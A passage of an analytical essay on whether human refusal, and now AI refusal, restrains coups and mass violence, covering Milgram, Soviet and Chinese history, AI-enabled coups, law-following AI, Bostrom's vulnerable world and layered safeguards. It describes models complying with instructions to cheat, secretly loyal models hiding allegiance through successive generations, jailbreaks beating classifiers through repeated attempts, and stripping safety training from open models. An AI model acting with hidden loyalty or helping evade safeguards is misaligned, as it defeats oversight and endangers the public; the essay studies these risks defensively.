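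In August 1991 eight senior Soviet officials failed to do this. Siegelbaum's *The August Coup* describes how they declared themselves a State Committee for the State of Emergency. The eight included the vice-president, the prime minister, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, so on paper they commanded nearly all the force in the country. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home, announced that he was ill and sent tanks into Moscow.

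But the plotters didn't arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called the coup illegal. State television showed this on that evening's main news. The plotters also held a televised press conference at which the Soviet vice-president's hands shook. Officers across the country could see that the coup might fail, and could assume that other officers had seen it too.

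Watkins writes in *Why the Attempted Coup d'État in the Soviet Union in 1991 Failed* that the plotters wanted the protests put down, by violence if necessary, but didn't want to give the orders themselves. Their subordinates were just as reluctant to take the blame. Commanders of the KGB's Alpha unit later said they had refused to storm the parliament. Several generals stalled or went over to Yeltsin, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

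Martin, who studied the resistance to the coup, concludes that military loyalties are likely to be volatile and that many coups are delicately balanced. Relying on soldiers' consciences is therefore risky. Some of the officers in Moscow surely didn't want to kill civilians, but others were waiting to see who would win and might have obeyed a more confident committee.

### What Milgram found

The psychologist Stanley Milgram studied obedience in people who faced no punishment for refusing. In 1961 and 1962 he recruited volunteers, nearly all of them men, for what he called a study of memory. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, using a machine with 30 switches marked from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an actor and received no shocks. In the version Milgram published first, the actor pounded on the wall at 300 volts and soon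 stopped answering. If the volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue, using up to four increasingly firm phrases. Of the 40 volunteers in this version, 26 (65 per cent) went on to 450 volts.

Milgram then varied the set-up.

| Version | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Actor in another room | 65% |
| Actor in the same room | 40% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | About 20% |
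| Two fellow volunteers (also actors) refuse first | 10% |
| Someone else works the switch while the volunteer helps | 93% |

Later researchers stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. Jerry Burger found in 2009 that 70 per cent of his American volunteers were ready to go past that point, compared with 82.5 per cent in one version of Milgram's experiment. A Polish team led by Dariusz Doliński reported in 2017 that 90 per cent of its volunteers pressed the last of ten switches.

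Critics doubt what these figures measure. Gina Perry found in Milgram's archive that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people harder, and that many volunteers suspected the shocks were fake. Those who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that volunteers went along because they thought they were helping science, not simply because they were ordered to. In Burger's study, nobody continued after the experimenter told them they had no other choice.

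So the figure of 65 per cent is a poor estimate of how many people would kill on command. The differences between versions of the experiment are more useful, though each version had only about 40 volunteers. Volunteers refused far more often after seeing two other people refuse, as the model of the soldier predicts, and they rarely refused when somebody else worked the switch.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

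The men of Reserve Police Battalion 101 could not have thought their victims were acting. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning used their post-war interrogations to reconstruct what happened on 13 July 1942 in the Polish village of Józefów. The battalion had about 500 men, mostly middle-aged reservists from Hamburg. Their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them they had to shoot the village's Jewish women, children and old people, and offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it.

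About a dozen men stepped forward. More dropped out once the shooting began, by asking for other work or by hiding. Browning estimates that they made up 10 to 20 per cent of those assigned to shoot. The rest kept shooting, and by evening the battalion had killed about 1,500 people.

Trapp didn't punish the men who stepped forward. Browning also notes that in decades of trials, no defence lawyer documented a case in which a German faced severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians. Refusing was therefore much less dangerous than in the invented example above, yet most of the men obeyed. Browning thinks many of them didn't want to look weak, or to leave a horrible job to their comrades. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), argues instead that they were antisemites who thought the killing was right. Either way, the few who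 refused didn't save the village, because enough other men carried out the killing.

Their superiors then made the work easier. In the next large massacre, auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did most of the shooting, and later the policemen mainly forced people onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka. As in Milgram's last version, few people refused once somebody else did the final act.

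### Beijing in 1989

The Chinese government declared martial law in Beijing on 20 May 1989, after weeks of protest in Tiananmen Square. Crowds blocked the first troops and argued with them, and the army pulled back. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his men into the city. Seven retired senior officers signed a letter against using the army on civilians.

The government replaced Xu, and a court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. It also brought in units from several parts of the country, so no single commander could stop the operation. On the night of 3 June the troops shot their way into the centre, killing hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Xu's old army, under other officers, was among the most violent units. Another unit, the 28th, stalled among angry crowds, and many of its men abandoned their vehicles.

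China's leaders had disagreed too, but by June they had removed their most prominent opponent and given a clear order. Xu had refused in private, so few soldiers could have known about it, whereas in Moscow people had watched Yeltsin's defiance on the evening news.

### When refusal stops an atrocity

A refusal is most effective when the ruler can't quickly replace whoever refuses and when others learn of it in time to join in. The Alpha unit was much harder to replace at short notice than a policeman in Józefów. Powerful people can also refuse early, before the killing becomes routine. In March 1943, when Bulgaria was about to hand over its Jews to Germany, Dimitar Peshev, the deputy speaker of parliament, protested with more than 40 other members, and so did leaders of the Orthodox Church. The government backed down, and about 48,000 Jews survived. But that same month Bulgarian officials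 deported more than 11,000 Jews from the parts of Greece and Yugoslavia that Bulgaria occupied. Bulgarians protested much more readily on behalf of Jews they saw as fellow Bulgarians.

The record probably understates this restraint, because historians can't easily count the massacres that rulers never ordered for fear that their soldiers would refuse. But the restraint is clearly unreliable. It works best when a ruler's followers already doubt him, and poorly if he can choose who does the killing and spread the work among them.

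### Whether machines refuse dishonest orders

If AI systems take over some of this work, it matters whether they refuse too. The best-known experiments on this concern cheating. In one, from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people reported ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest.

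Other participants had to leave the reporting to a simple program. About 75 per cent were honest when they had to specify which number it should report for each roll, but only about 15 per cent were honest when they could turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The dial let them cheat without specifying a false number, much as the plotters in Moscow wanted the protests put down without giving the order.

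The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for a human delegate and for a language model. In the die-roll task, people didn't ask the model to cheat significantly more than they asked the human. But the delegates behaved very differently when the instructions called for full cheating. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives the rates for GPT-4, the first model tested.

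| Task | Human delegates who complied | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross | 26% | 61% |

The human delegates refused even though they earned a bonus for following instructions. The difference remained when the researchers gave machines the instructions meant for humans and gave humans those meant for machines. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 also mostly complied.

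Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings, which ranged from a general reminder about fairness to a flat ban on misreporting die rolls. They placed each one either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's message. The ban at the end of the user's message worked best, and in the die-roll task it was the only warning that got most of the models other than GPT-4 to stop cheating in most cases. This is discouraging because developers can't write a separate ban for every possible misdeed, and users who want to cheat are unlikely to add one.

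These experiments are weak evidence about violence. The most anyone could earn from the die rolls was 60 cents, refusing had few consequences, and the models tested are now old. Developers also train models much harder to refuse help with killing than to refuse to cheat at dice, so a model that cheats may still refuse to help plan a massacre. The human rate of compliance can't be applied to violence either. Only 42 per cent of the human delegates would lie about a die roll for somebody else, while 65 per cent of Milgram's volunteers continued to the highest shock.

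The ability to copy an AI model may matter more than its average rate of obedience. If an order has to pass through ten people who decide independently, and each has a 42 per cent chance of obeying, all ten will obey only about once in 5,900 times. Ten copies of one model will tend to give the same answer to the same order. A shared refusal could stop the order everywhere at once, but if one copy complies, the others are likely to comply too.

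### Replacing the people a coup needs

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, that AI could free rulers from their dependence on others. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and can control robots that do a soldier's work. They describe three risk factors.

The first is AI openly loyal to one leader. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect this by default, because they expect pressure for military and government systems to follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to ask that their machines obey him. In one of their scenarios, developers rush out robot soldiers during a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority.

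The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could tell obedient systems to build a hidden allegiance to him into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. Military robots designed by those models might then pass every test and still follow his orders in a coup. Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions, though according to the report, such deception is basic and easy to discover for now.

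The third is exclusive access to the most capable systems. It makes the other two worse, because outside auditors with weaker AI might not find a loyalty that stronger AI had hidden.

A plotter wouldn't need to automate a whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Even within a unit, replacing a few soldiers could be enough. In Granovetter's example, all 100 soldiers end up refusing. If a machine that always obeys replaced one of them at random, the chain of refusals would stop at that point, and on average only about half as many would refuse. Real units aren't so neatly arranged, so one machine would seldom matter that much, but a few could if they replaced the people whom others watch.

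AI could also make the new ruler harder to remove. Strikes lose their force if machines can do the strikers' jobs, and he could eventually replace even the people who helped him take power.

Amodei has a similar fear. Autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people often refuse to go beyond a certain level of cruelty. He worries that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. His worry extends to democracies, because their safeguards against turning the army on citizens depend partly on how many people that would take. To his credit, he also counts AI companies among the possible culprits, though he runs one.

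### Physical work, slow institutions and rivals

These scenarios assume robots that can fully replace soldiers, and no army has them. People still build, charge, load and repair drones, and all of them can refuse. But a mechanic may not know what the drone he services will be used for. Milgram's volunteers rarely refused to help when somebody else worked the switch that gave the apparent shocks, even though they could hear the apparent effects.

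Some of the work of repression is mostly reading and listening. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and a great many informers for a population of some 16 million. AI could do much of that work without robots. Amodei expects that a powerful system could search billions of conversations for signs of disloyalty, so a government could stop people before they found each other and refused together.

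Armies and ministries also adopt new technology slowly. Forethought accepts that full automation will take time and that militaries will be cautious, but it expects competition between countries to reduce that caution, especially during a war. This seems right but incomplete. Slow adoption gives legislators time to write rules, though it doesn't ensure that they will.

A would-be dictator's rivals might have AI of their own. Davidson and his co-authors agree that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everybody had the same capabilities. Amodei replies that countermeasures will work only if the defenders have comparably powerful AI, and that whoever has the most powerful AI may keep extending their lead. He adds that even if several governments held each other in check, each could still repress its own population, which would have no such systems.

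### A dispute over military use in 2026

Companies that supply AI to an army can also refuse its demands. In January 2026 The Decoder reported that critics of Amodei's essay were pointing to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The next month the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

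The company in this dispute was in something like Xu Qinxian's position, in that it could refuse and its customer could look for another supplier. But nobody was proposing a coup, and a government has good reasons not to let a supplier decide how it fights.

A U.S. Defense Department directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own.

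### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

Soldiers in many countries have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue for a similar duty for AI agents, especially in government. A law-following agent would be loyal to the person it works for only within the law, and it wouldn't use illegal means to carry out a legal order. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, says the main legal novelty is giving agents duties without the full rights of a legal person.

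The case is strongest for governments because punishment after the fact works badly there. Officials often have legal immunity, and a president can pardon people who commit crimes for him. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants disagreed about whether lawsuits could control private companies' AI agents, but few disputed that the threat of liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters government employees. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that before governments give AI agents any power, they verify that the agents obey the law even when told not to.

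An agent that follows the law also has to understand it, and models have become much better at this. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But coups tend to happen where the law is in dispute. The Soviet plotters claimed that Gorbachev was too ill to govern and that the vice-president had lawfully taken over, and an agent that believed them would have obeyed them. In Beijing, the government had formally declared martial law. In Nazi Germany, jurists treated Hitler's will as a source of law, so obeying the law wouldn't have saved anyone in Józefów.

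Whoever decides how AI agents interpret the law also gains a great deal of power. The workshop's participants asked whether an agent should follow the wording of a statute or its purpose. Forethought considers training systems to follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, but warns that those people could have hidden intentions. If the systems defer to a committee instead, the committee could stage a coup, and if they interpret the rules themselves, somebody may find a loophole.

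A head of state who controls an AI system's training can also remove the refusals he dislikes, and a system secretly loyal to one person could follow the law until that person told it to stop. Rulers have long tried to shape their soldiers' beliefs, but they have had to influence thousands of separate people who also listen to their families and friends. A developer can change a model once and copy the result to every machine.

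Forethought therefore recommends outside audits for hidden loyalties, several independent suppliers of military AI, and rules that stop any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. For example, an army could put each small group of autonomous weapons under a different junior officer, so that a general who wanted to use many of them would have to go through human subordinates who could refuse. The army would lose some of the speed and savings that make automation attractive.

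## Whether these restraints survive widely available AI

Human subordinates can restrain a general who wants to misuse autonomous weapons, but they can't restrain a private person who has no subordinates and works with AI agents. The argument that such people will commit more catastrophic misuse has three premises:

1. Scarce skill, the danger of recruiting accomplices, the fear of punishment and the other restraints account for most of the rarity of catastrophic misuse.
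2. Widely available AI weakens several of these restraints at once.
3. Nothing replaces them in time.

If all three are true, catastrophic misuse becomes much more likely.

Denying the first premise, on the grounds that hardly anyone wants to kill thousands of people, doesn't by itself defeat the argument. The terms in the model of expected acts multiply, so if ability became a hundred times more common among the few who have the motive, there would still be a hundred times as many acts. The first premise matters because it determines how much worse things could get. If a restraint that stops 99,999 people in every 100,000 fails, acts could rise a hundred-thousandfold, but they could only double if the restraint had been stopping half of them.

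### How AI could weaken several restraints together

AI most obviously affects ability, because it could give one user both a weapons expert's knowledge and a large workforce. More people could then carry out an attack, and some might be more tempted to attempt one because they could do more damage.

AI could also make attackers harder to detect, so more attacks would succeed and the threat of punishment would deter fewer people. Investigators can use AI too, so it is unclear whether they or attackers would gain more.

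Existing defences may also become outdated. Laws, police methods and social norms developed slowly to deal with people who had ordinary human limits. Großmann points out that many institutions rely on friction. Anyone could submit hundreds of comments or applications to a public body, but few did because it took so long, and AI removes that obstacle. A police unit that can investigate a few dozen threats a week might have to search for the real ones among thousands of fakes.

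Finally, automation lets one person do more without helpers. A driver can steer one car into a crowd, but someone who controlled a fleet of self-driving cars could use them all at once.

An AI system can have these effects while giving only permissible help. Großmann imagines a small group of hackers who can break into familiar systems but would normally give up on an unfamiliar one. A model that explains the design, interprets logs and adapts existing code may give them everything they lacked.

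Small changes multiply if they affect different terms in the model. Suppose AI tripled the share of would-be attackers with the ability, doubled the share who get through, and raised the number of people with the motive by half. Catastrophic acts would become nine times as frequent, going from one every 125 years to one every 14.

However, an attacker may not be able to get all these benefits at once. An open-weight model run at home leaves no record with a company but is usually less capable than the best company models, so for now attackers often have to choose between capability and concealment.

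### What would have to replace scarce ability

If AI raised the ability share a thousandfold, from one in 100,000 to one in 100, the share of capable people who get through would have to fall from one in ten to one in 10,000 to keep the rate at 0.008 catastrophic acts a year. At 80 capable people a year, the authorities could miss only one of the 10,000 who would appear over 125 years, a record no police force has achieved against any crime.

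This calculation assumes that people who get the ability from AI are as likely to use it as those who already had it. They may be less likely, since many disturbed or angry people lack the patience for a long project. The essay *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* raises the broader objection that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. The next table keeps the thousandfold rise in ability but varies the share of newly able people who make an attempt. It assumes that everyone who was already able makes one.

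| Newly able people who make an attempt | Expected acts per year | Average wait | Share getting through that would restore 0.008 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 6 to 7 weeks | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.81 | 15 months | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.088 | 11 years | 1 in 110 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.016 | 63 years | 1 in 20 |

In the last row, a thousandfold rise in ability only doubles the number of catastrophes, and police could offset the increase by becoming twice as effective. The argument therefore depends heavily on how many people would follow through, which nobody has measured. An AI agent that did more of the work would require less patience from its user, so more people would follow through and the outcome would be closer to those in the higher rows.

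The third premise concerns both timing and strength, and it doesn't follow from the speed of AI progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them. The paper notes that a widening gap doesn't establish that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have a margin to spare. A gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. Judging the third premise requires looking at the particular replacements and what each could stop.

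### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point gain capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

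The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world. Governments can't reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few people, called the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

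Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need material that is very hard to produce, but Bostrom imagines that it had needed only glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not have warned his colleagues without spreading the idea. A government could have closed physics departments, but students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. He thinks many cities would have been destroyed even in an optimistic version of this history.

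The more damage a weapon does, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make something that killed billions, civilisation probably wouldn't last more than a few years. Bostrom defines such threats partly by the labour and skill they require, and AI agents supply both. AI could therefore make a weapon more dangerous in his sense even if nobody improved the weapon itself.

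He finds the usual countermeasures too limited to be a general solution. Secrecy fails because someone will eventually rediscover the secret, and controls on materials fail when the materials are widely available. Deterrence fails against the apocalyptic residual. He thinks this group could plausibly include more than one person in a million, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide.

That leaves extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Global governance would be necessary because a single country that refused to monitor its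 citizens could give an attacker a place to work.

A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay criticising Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, complains that people often misread Bostrom as simply calling for mass surveillance. The complaint is fair, since Bostrom makes surveillance conditional on a sufficiently dangerous technology and says he isn't judging whether it would be worthwhile overall. But the commenter limits Bostrom's claim to a biological weapon that could kill billions, when Bostrom also applies it to an easy way of destroying cities.

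He thinks governments might have to build the system before they know they need it, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days while the system would take years to build. They could then leave most of it switched off, though he admits that even an unused system would make oppression more likely.

The system would also need to be extremely accurate. Bostrom suggests that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. With 8,000 plotters worldwide, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. Even that ratio would require a test that identified every plotter and wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000. No method that police or psychologists now use to predict violence is nearly that accurate.

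### Replies to Bostrom

The economist Robin Hanson replied to a draft of the paper in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He doubted the common claim that guns, germs, planes and computers were making small groups steadily more dangerous, because he had never seen a data series showing it. He quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher on global risks, who looked at an index of weapon lethality and found that an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar. Sandberg also found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

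This is a good objection to the claim that the danger has already been rising for decades, but it is less good as a forecast. No one could have predicted Hiroshima from records of bomb damage up to July 1945. If AI removes a barrier that has held throughout the record, no upward trend will appear until the barrier fails.

Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". People can invent extreme scenarios that call for either more government or less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. Bostrom says almost nothing about the disadvantages of his remedies, on the grounds that people already know them. Hanson objects that a scholar who looks for new benefits of government should also look for new dangers.

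Surveillance could create more of the attackers it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that the apocalyptic residual isn't a fixed group and that totalitarianism radicalises many of its members. If surveillance slowly turned into tyranny, it would therefore enlarge this group, which would seem to justify more surveillance. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade.

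A novel isn't evidence, and Ćirković doesn't estimate how many people would react as she does. Aum Shinrikyo began in democratic Japan. But a much better documented objection to tyranny is that states have killed far more people than individuals have. Eight attacks a year that killed five thousand people each would kill 4 million people in a century. A surveillance system that prevented all of them but enabled one more genocide on the scale of the Holocaust would lead to more deaths than it prevented. If each attack killed a million people, the toll would be 800 million, far more than such a genocide would kill. Rulers with total surveillance could also identify soldiers and officials likely to refuse orders, and so remove one of the few restraints on their own power.

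Ćirković prefers to shrink the apocalyptic residual by deradicalising people, but Bostrom had already estimated that halving it would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He assumes that the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation is uncertain by several factors of ten, and that each tenfold range is about equally likely. Halving a number moves it by 0.3 of a tenfold range (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), so if the uncertainty covers three to six such ranges, halving the residual would prevent devastation in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

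That reasoning applies to whether civilisation is devastated at all, but not to the number of attacks that kill thousands. In the model, the number of such attacks is proportional to the number of people with the motive, so halving the number of those people halves the attacks. Deradicalisation therefore looks much more effective against these smaller catastrophes than against the devastation of civilisation.

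Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, so that researchers know which to avoid. But an attacker could read the same map. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) compares some dangerous ideas to demons in folk tales, which people can summon just by saying their true names.

Nielsen, a physicist, takes the hypothesis seriously. He contrasts it with a Friendly World Hypothesis, the view that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if governments stay as weak as they are now. He thinks many scientists and technologists assume this without arguing for it. Which hypothesis is right depends on whether there are "recipes for ruin", simple instructions for causing immense destruction that would be cheap to follow and nearly impossible to control.

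Like the others, he is unhappy with Bostrom's remedy, and says "the bad news is you now live under Big Brother". But he asks whether someone could design what he calls provably beneficial surveillance, which would detect catastrophic plots and leave people at least as free as they are today. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the typical East German, yet companies like it have done surprisingly little harm to individuals. He also notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight, so there may be easy improvements that nobody has tried. He doesn't yet have a design, and the record of companies like Apple is weak evidence that government surveillance would be safe, because governments can imprison people.

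### Resilience and defensive technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for starting with resilience, which means acting now so that society can absorb shocks and limit the damage. These shocks include a sudden rise in what attackers can do, for example because AI helps bioterrorists.

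They put much of the defence downstream of the model, where an attack would do its harm. A request for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, and the recipient's email filter and bank are better placed to detect the theft. Similarly, a hospital that detects an unusual disease early can save lives whether the attacker used a company's chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook.

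Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations based on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. This criticism would apply to the tables above if their numbers were meant as estimates. They prefer policies that help whatever the risk turns out to be, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Better disease detection is worth having even if no terrorist ever uses a biological weapon, because natural epidemics will happen.

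Their other proposals are more controversial. They think promoting competition and open models spreads defensive tools and prevents a dangerous concentration of power. They concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and they recommend it cautiously. It could also help a lone attacker, and whether it helps him or the defenders more depends on the target.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related approach, "d/acc", in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). The *d* stands for defence, among other things, and *acc* for acceleration. People would speed up technologies that protect without putting anyone in charge of everyone else, such as secure software, vaccines and cleaner indoor air, rather than slow all technology down. Bostrom supports a similar principle, differential technological development, but he would also slow dangerous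 technologies. He doubts that either measure is enough when a weapon is permanently easier to build than the defence against it.

Nielsen objects that markets supply too little of the protection that benefits everyone. Clean air in a railway station, for example, protects every passenger, but no passenger has much reason to pay for it. Buterin and Bostrom both leave this problem unsolved. Nielsen suggests that governments might tax AI companies for the harm their products do, including harm from open models, much as they tax pollution.

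### Software can be patched

The offence-defence balance is how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that this balance differs between fields, partly because some weaknesses are much easier to fix than others.

Software is one of the easier things to defend against attackers who use AI. A company that learns of a flaw can write a fix and send it to millions of computers, and an AI system that finds flaws for attackers can find them for the company too. The company may also be able to search for flaws before it releases the program, and so before attackers can.

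A security update protects only those who install it. Microsoft released one for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry program used that flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. If AI shortens the time an attacker needs to exploit a flaw from months to hours, organisations that are slow to update will suffer most.

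Protecting people from a new virus takes longer than patching software. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and one company had designed a vaccine within days. The first fully tested vaccines still didn't reach the public until December, because researchers had to test them on thousands of people and factories had to make them. Many people then refused them. An international coalition now aims to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. But an unchecked outbreak that doubled every five days would double 20 times in that period, growing from one case to about a million.

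Nielsen adds that how dangerous something is depends on circumstances as well as on physics and biology. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines, building codes and materials that don't burn. How dangerous a microbe is likewise depends on people's immunity and their surroundings. Filters, ventilation and good masks work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified, so people can have them in place before an attack. Biology favours the attacker today partly because few buildings have such protection, and that could change with enough money.

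### What safeguards can and cannot reach

While those defences are being built, AI developers and suppliers can try to keep dangerous help away from attackers. Developers usually begin by training a model to refuse dangerous requests. This works well on people who ask openly, including impulsive ones who might not try twice. It works less well on people who lie about their purpose or split a project into innocent-looking questions, as the hackers who misused Claude did. Großmann cites a mathematical result showing that if a model can't tell well-meaning users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the well-meaning users also helps the malicious ones.

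Developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to trick one model from 86 to 4.4 per cent, while blocking few extra legitimate requests. But an attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 4.4 per cent chance, 50 attempts would give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and one answer is far from enough to build a weapon.

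Großmann also reports a proof that some models could have harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The proof concerns specially constructed models, so it shows that efficient filtering can't be guaranteed to work for every model, but not that ordinary filters usually fail.

Monitoring accounts makes repeated attempts easier to catch, since someone who looks harmless in one conversation may look suspicious over 50. Monitoring fails if the user spreads their questions over several companies or opens new accounts. It also does little if the company bans a dangerous person and tells nobody, as happened before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Closer monitoring also gives the company more information about the private lives of millions of users who have done nothing wrong.

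Screening purchases has the great advantage of working whichever AI the attacker used. Ted Taylor, who designed nuclear weapons for the United States, thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for anyone who had the nuclear material, so guarding the material matters more than guarding the design. For biology, Bostrom suggests having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order, rather than letting everyone buy a machine to make it. Many companies that sell DNA already check customers and orders.

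AI can also weaken the screening of DNA orders, but companies can repair it. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that screening programs often missed versions of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. After their makers updated them, the programs caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. Screening does nothing about suppliers who don't take part or ingredients that are already widely available.

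The safeguards are much stronger together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they fail independently, and that refusals and classifiers stop nine in ten of the attackers who now get through, account monitoring stops nine in ten of the rest, and purchase screening stops nine in ten of those still left. One in 1,000 remains, which exactly offsets a thousandfold rise in ability. An open-weight model on a home computer breaks the assumption of independence because it avoids both of the company's safeguards at once. If one attacker in ten used such a model and faced only the purchase screening, the rate would be about 0.09 catastrophic acts a year, or one every 11 years instead of one every 125.

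Open-weight models are therefore the hardest problem for this approach. Großmann cites research finding that removing a published model's safety training is easier than increasing its underlying biological ability. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this on fairly small models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), and the gap in the models' knowledge remained after a good deal of further training on the missing subject. But the models could still use such information if it was in the prompt, so filtering the training data protects less against a user who can find the right documents.

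Governments could also forbid developers from publishing the most dangerous models. Narayanan and Kapoor think such restrictions are almost impossible to enforce, because many people already know how to build capable models, training is getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. They add that limiting AI to a few organisations creates single points of failure.

This argument is convincing for states and large companies, which can train their own models, but less so for the lone attacker, who for now can't afford to train a leading model and has to wait for somebody to publish one. Only a fairly small number of developers can train such a model, but all of them, in every country, would have to keep it from him, because one publication is enough and nobody can withdraw the copies. If open models stay only a few months behind the best ones, safeguards on company models will delay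 his access to each new ability by a few months, which helps only if defenders use the time well.

### No such attack so far

By October 2026 there was no public report of an attack that had killed hundreds of people or more with material help from AI. This is reassuring about the most extreme possibility. If eight catastrophic acts a year had become the norm in January 2026, when Amodei warned about amateurs and biological weapons, the chance of nine months without one would be about 1 in 400.

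Nine months without an attack is much weaker evidence against smaller increases. At 0.8 acts a year, a hundred times the original rate, there would still be about a 55 per cent chance of no attack in nine months. An ambitious attack might also take longer than that to prepare. The companies' safeguards were in place during this period, so the absence of attacks doesn't show whether the models were harmless, the safeguards worked, or the people who could have misused the models didn't want to.

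A single attack would be more informative. At the original rate of one every 125 years, the chance of an attack in any given year is 0.8 per cent, so one soon after capable models became widespread would be hard to attribute to chance. Investigators would still have to show that AI gave the attacker something he couldn't have found elsewhere, because the chatbot users who have committed murders so far mostly got information a search engine would have provided.

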